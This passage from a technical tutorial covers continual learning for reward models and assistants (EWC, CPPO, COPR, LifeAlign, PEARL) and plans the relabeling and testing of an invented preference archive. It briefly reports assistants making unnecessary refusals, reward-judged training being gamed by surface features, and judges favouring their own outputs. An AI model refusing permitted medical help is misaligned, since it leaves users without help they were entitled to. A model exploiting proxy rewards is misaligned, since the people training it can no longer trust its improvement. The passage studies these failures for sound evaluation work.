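Here $\theta_k$ is the current value of parameter $k$, $\tilde\theta_k$ is its value before the update, and $\Omega_k$ is its importance. In elastic weight consolidation (EWC), the best-known version, the importance measures how strongly the model's predictions on old data respond to a small change in the parameter. For a reward model, it is the average of $p(1-p)g_k^2$ over the old pairs, where $p$ is the predicted probability that raters prefer the first answer and $g_k$ is how fast the gap between the two scores changes with the parameter. If two parameters have importances of 10 and 0.1, moving each by 0.2 with $\lambda = 1$ adds a penalty of 0.2 for the first and 0.002 for the second. Once the company has calculated the importances, the update doesn't need the old pairs.

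Zhang, Lei and colleagues used a related penalty called MAS (memory aware synapses), based on how strongly the model's output responds to each parameter. With it, accuracy on relationship posts fell only to 72.0%, so the penalty prevented about half the loss. Accuracy on the new categories was almost the same with the penalty (74.8%) as without it (75.0%).

An output penalty compares the reward model's predictions on old pairs before and after the update:

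$$\sum_{i \in \text{new}} L_i + \lambda \sum_{j \in \text{old}} \left[\tilde p_j \ln\frac{\tilde p_j}{p_j} + (1-\tilde p_j)\ln\frac{1-\tilde p_j}{1-p_j}\right]$$

The probabilities $\tilde p_j$ and $p_j$ are the old and current predictions for pair $j$, and the expression in brackets is the KL divergence between them. If the old model predicted a preference with 85% probability, the divergence is 0.008 when the current model predicts 80% and 0.27 when it predicts 50%. This penalty requires the old prompts and answers but not their labels, and it preserves the old model's mistakes along with its correct predictions.

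In *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) derive a weight penalty like EWC's as an approximation to the output penalty for small parameter changes. The approximation gets worse the further the update moves the model.

### CPPO and COPR

CPPO (continual proximal policy optimization) also limits forgetting in the assistant, which it trains with reinforcement learning. One term in the objective rewards high-scoring answers, and a retention term penalizes the squared change in an answer's log probability since the previous task. CPPO weights both terms for each answer according to how likely the answer was and how well it scored.

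| Answer's probability | Answer's score | Weight on learning | Weight on retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Raised | Raised |
| High | Low | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | High | Raised | Lowered |
| Low | Low | Lowered | Lowered |

Answers near the average on either measure have a weight of 1 for both terms. The reasoning is that the assistant should keep likely answers that score well and be free to change likely answers that score badly.

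Zhang, Lei and colleagues used the same two sets of Reddit posts and scored the resulting summaries with a larger reward model trained on all the comparisons. Summaries scored 2.50 after reinforcement learning on one set and then the other with no protection against forgetting, 2.67 after retraining on both sets together, and 3.21 with CPPO. Human-written summaries scored 2.90.

CPPO's lead over retraining seems to come mostly from steadier training and probably has little to do with forgetting. After the first set alone, when there was nothing to forget, CPPO already scored 3.18 and ordinary reinforcement learning 2.63, a gap as large as the one at the end.

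*COPR* (2024) (continual optimal policy regularization) does without a reward model and trains the assistant directly on ranked answers, as DPO does. DPO's loss always falls a little further if the preferred answer gains on the rejected one, so replaying the same few old pairs can push the gap ever wider. COPR gives each answer a fixed target instead:

$$P^*_t(y) = \frac{p_{t-1}(y)\, e^{a(y)/\beta}}{\sum_{y'} p_{t-1}(y')\, e^{a(y')/\beta}}$$

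The target $P^*_t(y)$ is the share of the probability that answer $y$ should get among the stored answers to a prompt, $p_{t-1}(y)$ is the probability the assistant gave it before task $t$, and $a(y)$ is a bonus for its rank. The published version of *COPR* (Zhang, Gui and colleagues, 2025) draws a random number between 0 and 1, with an average of 1/3, for each pair of answers. The preferred answer gets this number as its bonus, and the rejected answer gets its negative. If the assistant found both answers equally likely and $\beta$ is 1, a draw of 1/3 gives the preferred answer a target of 66%.

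The training objective has a fitting term for the new task and a retention term for each earlier one:

$$\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{new}}\big(\ln P(y) - \ln P^*_t(y)\big)^2 + \sum_{i<t} \lambda_i \Big[\operatorname*{mean}_{\text{stored},\,i}\big(\ln P(y) - \ln P^*_i(y)\big)^2 - d_i\Big]$$

$P(y)$ is the share the current assistant gives to the answer. The retention term makes the same comparison on a stored 5% of each earlier task's data, using that task's original targets. The threshold $d_i$ is the deviation at the start of the new task. If the deviation exceeds it, the weight $\lambda_i$ rises automatically, and it falls again once the deviation shrinks. The 2024 version measured both deviations with a KL divergence. Both versions add an ordinary imitation loss on the best answer to keep the text fluent.

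Zhang, Gui and colleagues trained Llama 7B on three tasks in a row: answering questions from Anthropic's dataset, summarizing Reddit posts, and completing film reviews in a positive tone. A separate model scored each task from 0 to 1 at the end.

| Method | Questions | Summaries | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining on all the data with reinforcement learning | 0.867 | 0.799 | 0.692 |
| COPR | 0.866 | 0.789 | 0.680 |
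| DPO with 5% replay | 0.828 | 0.775 | 0.672 |
| CPPO | 0.821 | 0.756 | 0.649 |

Retraining scored highest on every task, though its lead over COPR was smaller than the variation between its own runs. Removing COPR's retention term lowered the average over the three tasks from 0.778 to 0.712, and replacing it with ordinary replay gave 0.752. In the 2024 version, raising the share of old data stored from 1% to 10% improved the average only from 0.764 to 0.784.

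A second sequence used one dataset of human preferences, with its 18 subject areas split into three groups. CPPO averaged 0.890, retraining 0.879 and COPR 0.877. Zhang, Gui and colleagues explain that CPPO depends on a reward model with a weight penalty, which works better with new subjects than with new kinds of task. This sequence is closer to a preference archive, where the subjects vary but the task stays the same.

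### MetaRM and LifeAlign

The next method, MetaRM, works only on the reward model and deals with newer answers that nobody has labeled. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Alleviating Shifted Distribution in Human Preference Alignment through Meta-Learning*, noticed that as an assistant improves, its reward model gives nearly the same score to all its answers. MetaRM aims to spread these scores out again while keeping the order of the original pairs. Each training step has four parts:

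1. Take several answers by the current assistant to the same prompt and calculate how far apart their scores are.
2. Move the reward model's parameters temporarily in the direction that spreads the scores further.
3. At this temporary position, calculate the Bradley-Terry loss on the original labeled pairs.
4. Return to the starting position and apply the correction from that loss.

The reward model moves towards parameters where separating the new answers doesn't disrupt the old rankings. Its accuracy on held-out original pairs was about the same as with normal training.

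Dou and colleagues repeated this for several rounds with Llama 2 7B, without collecting new labels. In each round, GPT-4 compared the assistant's answers with the starting model's on 100 prompts. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, the assistant won 39, 62, 73 and then 67 comparisons. Its wins also fell by 5 or 6 in the last round on harmlessness and on summaries. A drop of that size on 100 prompts could be chance, but it happened on all three datasets, and the number of wins fell in human evaluations too.

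The spreading step uses new answers that have no labels, so MetaRM learns which answers are better only from the old pairs. It can therefore help with input change but not with label change. If refusals are preferred in the old pairs on medical questions, MetaRM will score refusals even further above careful answers, though the careful answers are better.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *LifeAlign*, criticize CPPO and COPR for using only two or three tasks. They trained Qwen 2.5 7B on six preference datasets in a row, covering instructions, helpfulness, harmlessness and factual truth. Like COPR, LifeAlign updates the assistant itself. It replays stored pairs with a modified DPO loss:

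$$-(1-\sigma(r))^2 \ln \sigma(r)$$

Here $\sigma(r)$ is the probability that the assistant's scores assign to the label. The factor in front is 0.64 when $\sigma(r)$ is 0.2 and 0.01 when it is 0.9, so pairs the assistant already ranks confidently in agreement with the label hardly affect the update, while the rest keep more of their influence.

After each task, LifeAlign also edits the update. It first discards the smallest components as noise, then halves the part that lies in the same directions as updates from earlier tasks. Suppose a model has two parameters, an earlier task changed only the first, and the new update is (0.6, 0.8). LifeAlign applies (0.3, 0.8).

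An LLM judge scored the final assistant 57.4 on average across the six tasks. Ordinary replay scored 49.1, EWC 46.2, CPPO 46.1, and training in sequence with no protection against forgetting 39.7. Training on all six datasets at once scored 57.0. Most of the gain came from editing the updates, which scored 55.6 alone, compared with 51.8 for the modified loss alone.

### When forgetting is the aim

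In all of these experiments, the later data cover other tasks or subjects. None of the sequences deliberately reverses an earlier standard, so any fall in an earlier score counts as damage. After a guideline is withdrawn, however, a lower score on the old labels can result from a correct update. By the current standard, 46% of batch 1's medical labels are wrong, so an ideal reward model would match only 54% of them, while one that had learned the old preferences perfectly would match 85%. A company that measured forgetting on these labels would count an ideal update as a 31-point loss.

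The guards would also hinder that update. Suppose the old reward model gives a refusal an 85% chance of beating careful help, and the new guideline calls for the opposite. Moving from 85% to 15% would incur an output penalty of 1.21 per pair, over 100 times the penalty for moving to 80%. COPR's targets slow the change as well. If an assistant gives careful help a 20% share of the probability, an average bonus sets the next target at only 33%. Two further updates on new labels would raise the target to 49% and then 65%, if the retention term didn't pull it back towards the old targets.

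LifeAlign is the least suitable method for a reversed guideline. Once the assistant has learned the new guideline, a replayed label that prefers refusal contradicts it, and the modified loss gives such pairs the most influence. If the assistant favors careful help 85% of the time, an outdated label produces a correction about 107 times as large as a valid one, compared with less than six times as large under ordinary DPO. LifeAlign would also halve much of the update that undoes the refusal rule, because that update moves back along the same direction as the earlier change.

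*PEARL* (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy, 2026) addresses selective forgetting in a different setting. Its system is a network of about 100,000 parameters that chooses which of several language models' answers to show a user, then learns from the user's rating of that answer. The network represents each combination of user and answer with 128 numbers and tracks how much evidence it has for each direction in that space. It tries uncertain options more often.

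Normally, each rating makes the network more certain. In PEARL, if a prediction misses by more than is usual for that user, the network becomes less certain, but only in the direction of that answer. A user who switches from preferring short answers to long ones may still care about a formal tone, and forgetting everything equally would make the system relearn the preference for formality. Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy calculate that if about 5 of the 128 directions have changed, uniform forgetting has to add roughly 25 times as much total uncertainty as selective forgetting to have the same effect on those 5.

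They tested PEARL on PRISM, the dataset in which people scored chatbot answers, and simulated the change by inverting all the ratings of half the users. The average rating on a scale from 0 to 1 was 0.641 with PEARL and 0.616 without the selective forgetting step. A sliding window reached 0.560 at best, and random choice 0.542. When no ratings were inverted, PEARL scored 0.681, about the same as a system that always chose the answer with the highest predicted rating (0.684). Because the simulation inverted every rating of the affected users, it tested forgetting some users' old ratings while keeping other users' ratings, but not the harder case in which one person's views change only on some matters.

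PEARL also relies on a stream of fresh ratings to find out what has changed, and an old archive doesn't provide one. But a company that has relabeled a blind sample already knows which stratum changed, so it can apply the guards selectively. It can replay only general and safety pairs, or calculate the output penalty only on those. A weight penalty is harder to restrict, because even if the company calculated the importances from general and safety pairs alone, some of the parameters it protected would also produce the medical scores. None of the experiments above tests selective guards on a reward model.

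### When to use these methods instead of retraining

If the company has its archive, it can usually avoid forgetting by retraining the reward model on every pair whose label is still valid. Wolf and colleagues got their best results with all the batches, and Meta retrained on all batches for its AI characters. Zhang, Gui and colleagues call retraining a very strong baseline, and LifeAlign matched but did not beat training on all its datasets together.

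Retraining takes more computing time than updating. A full run on the invented archive processes 100,000 pairs, compared with 14,500 for an update on batch 4 plus 5% of the older pairs. For a single reward model and an archive of this size, that saving is unlikely to justify a method that needs its own tuning and tests. The saving matters more if the company updates every day, has a much larger archive, or wants to update the assistant itself, since the assistant has to write new answers throughout reinforcement learning.

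Sometimes the old pairs are unavailable. Zhang, Lei and colleagues cite privacy as a reason, and describe a developer who adapts an open model to a specialized subject without access to its original training data. A company may also lack old pairs because it bought the reward model from another developer or deleted a batch.

A company that has deleted its old pairs cannot replay them or calculate an output penalty on them. It can apply an output penalty to new pairs instead, but Luo and colleagues show that this protects the old subjects only if the new data resemble them. A weight penalty still works if the company calculated each weight's importance before deleting the data.

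Luo and colleagues propose a method that needs only copies of the model saved before and after the earlier training. They treat the parameters that changed most during that training as the important ones and penalize further changes to them. Their experiments used models that process images and text, so a company would have to test the method on a reward model.

A company that deleted a batch because a regulator ordered it should get legal advice before using any of these guards. They preserve what the model learned from the deleted data, and the order may cover the model too.

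### Replaying part of the invented archive

Suppose the company updates its reward model on batch 4 and replays a random 10% of the older batches. The sample from batch 1 has 4,000 pairs, 400 of them medical. The preference has reversed in about 176 of those, so replaying them would teach the model the refusal rule again.

The table uses the same assumptions about medical pairs as the earlier estimates for dropping batch 1, plus the assumption that the update runs long enough for the reward model to fit the new mixture.

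| Training data for the update | Pairs | Safety pairs | Medical pairs that follow the old rule | Predicted preference for careful help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch 4 only | 10,000 | 500 | 0 | 85% |
| Batch 4 and 10% of batches 1 to 3 | 19,000 | 950 | 176 | 70% |
| The same, without batch 1's medical pairs | 18,600 | 950 | 0 | 85% |
| The same, with batch 1's medical pairs relabeled | 19,000 | 950 | 0 | 85% |

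Relabeling the 400 medical pairs takes about 900 votes, with two votes on each pair and a third where they disagree. At 50 cents a vote, that costs only about $450. It gives the company 400 medical pairs with current labels, including comparisons between refusals and careful answers that batch 4 may lack. The sample should leave out the 500 medical pairs set aside for testing.

A random sample is also a poor way to choose safety pairs, because a type of safety request with 25 examples in the whole archive would have about five in the update. The company could instead replay all 4,500 older safety pairs with a weight of 0.1 each. Their total weight would equal that of a 10% sample, so safety wouldn't take up a larger share of the training, but the effective sample size of the safety data would rise from 950 to about 1,650.

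COPR gained little from storing 10% of the old data instead of 1%, but that doesn't show a small sample is enough here. Its tasks were broad, and its average scores could hide the loss of a rare kind of request.

### Whether reinforcement learning forgets less

Even if the reward model retains everything it learned from the old data, the assistant can lose a behavior that the reward model still rewards. Reinforcement learning only corrects answers that the assistant writes during training. If a training run contains mostly medical prompts and no dangerous requests, the assistant may get worse at refusing such requests, and the reward model will have no refusals to score.

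Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on example answers by training Qwen 2.5 3B on mathematics, chemistry or tool use, then testing it on unrelated benchmarks. When the two methods improved the model equally on the new task, reinforcement learning left its other abilities almost unchanged, while fine-tuning damaged them, most severely after training on mathematics.

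Their explanation is that reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of answers the model already writes, while fine-tuning can pull it towards text it would never have produced. The KL divergence from the starting model, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting fairly well, and a fitted curve accounted for 71% of the variation in the language model experiments. In a small image classification test, fine-tuning on correct labels chosen to stay as close as possible to the original model caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

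In July 2026, however, Luo and colleagues found severe forgetting with both methods when they trained vision-language models on five recent tasks in a row, including navigation, puzzles and questions about financial charts. They argue that earlier studies used old benchmarks, which the models may have seen before, or tasks that were too similar. They also found that penalizing divergence on the new task's prompts made the new task harder to learn without protecting the old ones.

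The two results are partly compatible, because reinforcement learning can cause less forgetting than fine-tuning and still cause a lot. Shenfeld and colleagues mostly measured whether one round of training damaged general abilities, while Luo and colleagues measured whether a model kept each newly learned skill through several more rounds. Luo and colleagues' repeated training is closer to what a company does when it keeps updating its assistant, but neither study used a reward model trained on human preferences.

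A company can reduce the risk easily, because reinforcement learning needs only prompts. Each run can include prompts from every stratum, including old safety tests, and the current reward model can score the answers. Even the prompts from batch 1's medical pairs are usable, apart from the 500 reserved for testing, because the run doesn't use their outdated labels.

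## Applying the remedies in order and checking the result

In the invented archive, batch 1's medical pairs need new labels, but its general and safety pairs can stay as they are. The archive also has too few answers by the current assistant. The company has to set aside its test pairs before it trains anything.

### The plan

The first step is to settle the guideline. If someone edits it halfway through the relabeling, the new labels will follow two versions. The company then takes the 1,500 batch 1 pairs that current raters have already judged blind, 500 from each stratum, out of the training data and keeps them for testing. The rest of the work on the data looks like this:

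| Work | Pairs | New votes |
|---|---|---|
| Add a third vote to test pairs on which the first two raters disagreed | 375 | 375 |
| Relabel the rest of batch 1's medical pairs | 3,500 | 4,500 |
| Keep the rest of batch 1's general and safety pairs at full weight | 35,000 | 0 |
| Collect new training pairs from the current assistant's answers | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Collect new test pairs from the current assistant's answers | 1,500 | about 3,500 |

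This takes about 11,400 votes, or $5,700 at 50 cents a vote, and leaves 101,500 training pairs.

Most of the relabeled medical pairs get one new vote, like every other pair in the archive. To test whether more votes help, Nie and colleagues had three raters judge each pair in a set, then trained reward models on only the unanimous pairs, on all the votes, or on one random vote per pair. All three versions scored between 70.6% and 71.0% on test pairs with unanimous labels. But the raters were judging how engaging a reply was, and the researchers warn that factual questions may need stricter agreement. The plan therefore allows three votes each for about 500 pairs whose answers state different facts, such as different doses. Sen Sharma and colleagues warn that raters' reading of a revised guideline can drift during a large job, which is a reason to mix in reference pairs with known labels.

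If old and new labels had disagreed on only 25% of the medical pairs, as current raters do among themselves, the company could have kept the old labels. If most of the affected pairs had contained two refusals, it would have needed new answers to the same prompts. A company that couldn't afford raters for all 3,500 pairs could exclude them, or have an LLM judge sort them with a method such as TRACE and pay people to check a sample. If the change had been slow and nobody could date it, a discount within the medical stratum would have been suitable.

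The case for leaving the safety pairs alone is less certain, because the sample can't rule out that 8% of their preferences have reversed, or 120 of the remaining 1,500. Relabeling all 1,500 would cost only $750, which is worth paying if the company has edited its safety rules since batch 1. For the general pairs, as calculated earlier, one new vote each would gain nothing.

The 3,000 new training pairs could include 1,500 medical prompts, 1,000 safety tests and 500 prompts on subjects that the archive barely covers, such as grief. To find useful prompts, Nie and colleagues look for those where several answers by the same assistant get very different scores from the reward model. They found it unreliable to select prompts whose answers scored low, because long conversations scored lower regardless of quality, which made role-play and romance prompts four times too common. Melikidze and colleagues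 also got their best reward models from pairs with a large plausible gap in quality. If the existing reward model judged the current assistant's answers as accurately as older ones, the company could skip the new training pairs.

The company then trains a new reward model on all 101,500 pairs at full weight. If most labels had come from models rather than people, it could train in two stages, as Cohere did for its Command A model. According to *Command A* (2025), Cohere trained the reward model first on about 4 million lower-quality pairs that a group of reward models had relabeled, then on about 350,000 high-quality pairs with a peak learning rate about 13 times lower. With this order, training on the lower-quality pairs could not undo what the model learned from the high-quality ones.

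Finally, reinforcement learning starts from an assistant checkpoint that predates batch 1 and uses prompts from every stratum.

### Why the order matters

Suppose the company had started by halving the weight of each earlier batch, and had then tested the reward model before sampling any old pairs. On pairs that compare a refusal with careful help, the model would predict that raters prefer careful help 74% of the time, when the true figure is 85%. Because it would still score careful help higher, it would match 85% of current labels, as a perfect model would. The company would have no reason to sample batch 1, and the reversed preferences would stay in the training data.

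The harm is that the gap between the scores would be 1.05 points instead of 1.76. Reinforcement learning optimizes for these scores, so a refusal could beat a careful answer with a smaller advantage in some other respect, such as a warmer tone. A company that had sampled first would have found the reversals and relabeled the pairs, leaving nothing for the discount to correct.

Discounting after relabeling causes a different problem if each pair has only one date. A relabeled batch 1 pair that still has its original date would get one eighth the weight of a batch 4 pair, so the 3,500 relabeled pairs would count for about as much as 440 new ones, although their labels are as recent as any in the archive.

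Replacing the old date with the new one doesn't solve this. The answers still come from an earlier model, and a DPO run that selects recent pairs would now include them. The company needs separate dates for three things:

- The date of each vote determines any discount for label change.
- The date of the answers, along with the model that wrote them, determines whether a pair is suitable for DPO.
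- The date of the prompt shows whether the archive still reflects what users ask.

The blood pressure pair from earlier might have a 2023 prompt, 2023 answers, one vote from 2023 and three from 2026.

After training the new reward model and before training the assistant, the company should use the new model to replace any labels or example answers that came from the old one. It should also budget for another small batch of preference data afterwards, because the retrained assistant will write different answers.

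### Two labels for every test pair

Each of the 1,500 reserved pairs has an old label and at least two current votes, so these pairs can test both whether the reward model has learned the current standard and whether it still follows the old one. The 1,500 new test pairs have only current labels and measure accuracy on answers the assistant writes today.

People should provide all the current test labels. If the company used an LLM judge to label training pairs, a test with that judge's labels would give the reward model a higher score for learning the judge's habits. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) demonstrate a related effect. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, and trained small models on each set of answers. The same three models then judged the small models against each other.

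GPT-4o and Gemini strongly favored the small models trained on their own answers. With Mistral 7B as the small model, the bias was about as large as if each judge gave the model it had trained 62% of the wins and the other judge gave that same model 38%. There was almost no bias between GPT-4o and Llama, so the effect depends on the models involved. It was strongest on subjective questions, where a company most needs human labels. The small models learned from the judges' answers rather than their labels, so the size of the effect may differ for preference data.

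Based on the earlier estimates, a reward model that has fully learned the current standard should match about 85% of single current labels but only 54% of the old medical ones. A model that still follows the old standard perfectly would match about 54% of the current labels and 85% of the old ones. The sample put the share of reversed preferences between 36% and 52%, so agreement with the old labels of about 49% to 60% would fit a complete update. Agreement with both sets of labels should not change in the general and safety strata.

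Real reward models fall short of these ceilings. A model that picks the majority's answer 90% of the time would match 78% of individual current medical labels and 53% of the old ones. The ceiling is also lower for harder pairs. If raters disagree on 35% of the new test pairs because the current assistant's answers are close in quality, even a perfect model would match only 77% of individual labels.

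Testing on single votes can also hide progress. In the experiment by Nie and colleagues, training on the new pairs raised accuracy on single-vote test labels from 59.0% to at most 60.2%, and on unanimous labels from 66.8% to about 71%. But unanimous pairs are easier to judge. At this archive's error rate, three raters would agree on only 63% of pairs, and leaving out the rest would remove most questions of taste. The company should report results for single votes, majority labels and unanimous pairs separately.

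### What each failure looks like

The table shows the ideal results for single labels on the 500 reserved medical pairs, and what else to look for.

| What happened | Current labels | Old labels | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete update | 85% | 54% | General and safety results stay the same |
| No update | 54% | 85% | General and safety results stay the same |
| Update on half the reversed pairs | 70% | 70% | General and safety results stay the same |
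| Loss of medical judgment | Near 50% | Near 50% | Results for other subjects may fall too |
| Forgetting in another stratum | 85% | 54% | Safety results, for example, fall on both sets of labels |
| Outdated labels still in the mixture | 85% | 54% | The model predicts a preference for careful help well below 85% |
| The judge's taste taking over | Below 85% | Varies | Agreement with the judge is much higher than with people |

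The old labels can't be the only test of an update, as the fourth row shows. A model that guesses would match 50% of them, close to the 54% that a fully updated model matches, so only the current labels can reliably distinguish the two.

If there has been no update, the company should check the reward model's starting checkpoint and its other datasets for traces of batch 1. Results of about 70% on both sets suggest that the relabeling missed some pairs, perhaps because someone filed medical questions as general ones.

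Accuracy in another stratum can fall by chance, so any drop should be compared with its standard error. If the old and new reward models choose different answers on 10% of the 500 safety pairs, the standard error of the change in accuracy is 1.4 points. A drop of less than about 3 points could then be noise, but a drop of 10 points could not.

Besides forgetting, such a drop could come from the new medical labels, since learning them can affect other subjects. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) studied an extreme case, in which researchers trained reward models on 1,000 pairs that labeled the harmful answer as the better one. The pairs came from eight kinds of advice, including medical, legal and financial. The reward models preferred harmful answers far more than language models trained on the same pairs did. Careful medical help isn't harmful advice, so correct relabeling shouldn't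 cause this. But if a company reversed every old label that favored a refusal, some of the new labels would favor dangerous answers. The safety tests are therefore worth repeating even though no safety label has changed.

A discount would have hidden the problem in the sixth row. The company can detect it by averaging the reward model's predicted probabilities over the roughly 220 test pairs that compare a refusal with careful help. A model trained on the untouched archive would predict that raters prefer careful help 57% of the time, but they chose it in 85% of the actual votes. With two votes on each pair, the standard error of the 85% figure is 1.7 percentage points.

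The pattern in the last row is easiest to see on pairs that differ in one matter of taste. In the earlier example, 45% of current raters preferred the longer of two equally good answers, while a judge chose it 95% of the time. A reward model that had learned the judge's taste would match 95% of the judge's labels on such pairs but only 45% of people's. These pairs are a small part of the general stratum, so they would barely change its average.

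### Why an accurate reward model isn't enough

A reward model that passes all these tests may still produce a worse assistant. In *Lecture 8* of his course on post-training, Lambert calls reward model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy". The reward model learns to predict labels, and the labels stand in for what people want, but the company cares about how good the assistant is.

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts its usefulness in best-of-16 sampling, in which an assistant writes 16 answers and the reward model selects one. In the accuracy benchmark, the reward model must pick the one good answer out of four, so guessing scores about 25%. Across 113 reward models, the correlation between benchmark score and usefulness was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect match.

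The results were different with reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train the same assistant, which initially averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Very poor reward models produced worse assistants, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similar ones, about as good as an assistant trained with DPO, which averaged 60.3. Results fell sharply when the reward model came from a different model lineage than the assistant or had trained on different kinds of prompts. Malik and colleagues conclude that accuracy is necessary but not sufficient.

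One likely reason for the difference is that best-of-16 sampling only selects from answers the assistant already writes, while reinforcement learning changes what it writes, which can lead to overoptimisation. For the archive, a couple of points of accuracy may therefore matter less than building the reward model from the same starting model as the assistant. The prompts matter too, because most of those in the archive are old and reinforcement learning may use recent ones. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) argues that accuracy on other models' answers can mislead, and that the relevant test uses the prompts and answers that appear in training. The 1,500 new test pairs come closest to that test.

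Two judges with the same accuracy can also reach their verdicts for different reasons. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two language models, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B, that write out their reasoning before choosing an answer. They used Gemini 3 Pro to check whether the reasons behind each correct choice matched a reference explanation.

| Benchmark | Correct choices, RRM-32B | Correct choices, Qwen3-14B | Unsound reasons, RRM-32B | Unsound reasons, Qwen3-14B |
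|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

The last two columns give the share of correct choices made for unsound reasons. In one example, a user is upset about a presentation that went badly. The judge correctly prefers the sympathetic answer, but does so because it has bullet points. An assistant trained on this judge's choices can learn to write bullet points without sympathy.

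When Lai and colleagues used each judge to train the same 8-billion-parameter assistant, the judges' rewards rose steadily in both runs. The assistant trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving on outside tests, while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed. Across all the judges they tried, label accuracy correlated with the assistant's final performance at only 0.22 to 0.38. A score that counted a choice only if both the label and the reasons were right correlated at 0.92 to 0.96.

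These correlations come from a handful of judges whose accuracy on HelpSteer3 varied by only about three points, so any link between accuracy and the other measures would have been hard to detect. Gemini 3 Pro also wrote the reference explanations that it then used for checking. But the contrast between the first two judges doesn't depend on those correlations. A company that uses an LLM judge can compare the judge's reasons with the one-line reasons that human raters gave. An ordinary reward model gives no reasons, but the company can reformat the answers in some test pairs, for instance by removing bullet points, and see whether the model's choices change.

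Nie and colleagues, working on a real product, normally expect their reward model to score a new version of the assistant higher than the previous one in 50% to 65% of comparisons, which is the new version's win rate. For version 12, the win rate was 70.7% with a reward model trained on user conversations but only 43.7% with one trained on internal conversations. In the live test, users' depth of engagement fell by 2.9%. The team now treats a large gap between the two reward models as a warning and tries to keep a new version's win rate below 65%. A company could do the same by training a second reward model on a separate part of its data.

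### Testing the assistant

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing the final system with fresh human judgments, adversarial prompts, safety tests and calibration checks. For the human judgments, raters can talk to the old and new assistants at once and choose between their replies at each turn. Nie and colleagues continue the conversation with a randomly chosen reply, regardless of the rater's preference, so that the history doesn't favor either model.

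The most important test for this archive is whether the assistant still refuses medical questions it should answer. The company needs recent medical prompts that call for help, and a smaller set that call for a refusal, such as a question about how much of a drug would be fatal, because an assistant that answered everything would get a perfect score on the first set. Results also depend heavily on where the prompts come from. Over 15 versions of Meta's characters, unnecessary refusals fell to under 5% on prompts from users but only to about 20% on internal ones. Refusals rose temporarily on both kinds of prompts, so a good result for one version doesn't guarantee the same for later ones.

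Rare safety cases need their own tests because they barely affect the average. If a dangerous type of request makes up one in 200 safety pairs, the 500 safety test pairs would contain two or three examples. Even if the reward model got all of them wrong, its safety score would fall by only about half a percentage point. *CriticHack* (2026) describes a similar problem in robotics, where the overall success rate rose during training while one type of failure became more common.

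The company should therefore write a separate set of prompts for each serious type of request. If the assistant handles 60 such prompts without a mistake, its true failure rate could still be as high as 5%. Ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 prompts with no mistakes. Each set should include indirect and disguised requests, since people who want a harmful answer rarely ask for it plainly.

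The check should also cover general ability. In one of Lai and colleagues' runs, training with a judge raised the assistant's results on open-ended questions but lowered its score on a 2025 mathematics exam from 67.6 to 58.3. A test that covered only medical, safety and chat questions would not have shown this loss.

The last tests cover raters whose views differ from the majority's. Suppose one group supplies 10% of the votes, and the reward model matches 85% of the other raters' labels but only 55% of this group's. The overall result is 82%, which looks like a small shortfall. The gap is even harder to see with majority labels, because this group would form a majority of three randomly chosen raters on only about 3% of pairs. The company therefore has to store each vote with the rater's group and report results by group. With 1,000 votes on a stratum's test pairs, about 100 would come from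 this group, enough to detect a 30-point gap but not a 5-point one.

Two benchmarks apply the same idea to reward models in general. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests them on individual users' preferences, and *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) tests their knowledge of different cultures. Both also check whether the reward models that rank higher lead an assistant to give better answers. The company can check its own groups by asking raters from each one to compare the old and new assistants' answers. If raters prefer the new assistant overall but one group prefers the old one, more votes from that group on the affected subjects would show whether the guideline requires the change or the relabeling left the group out.
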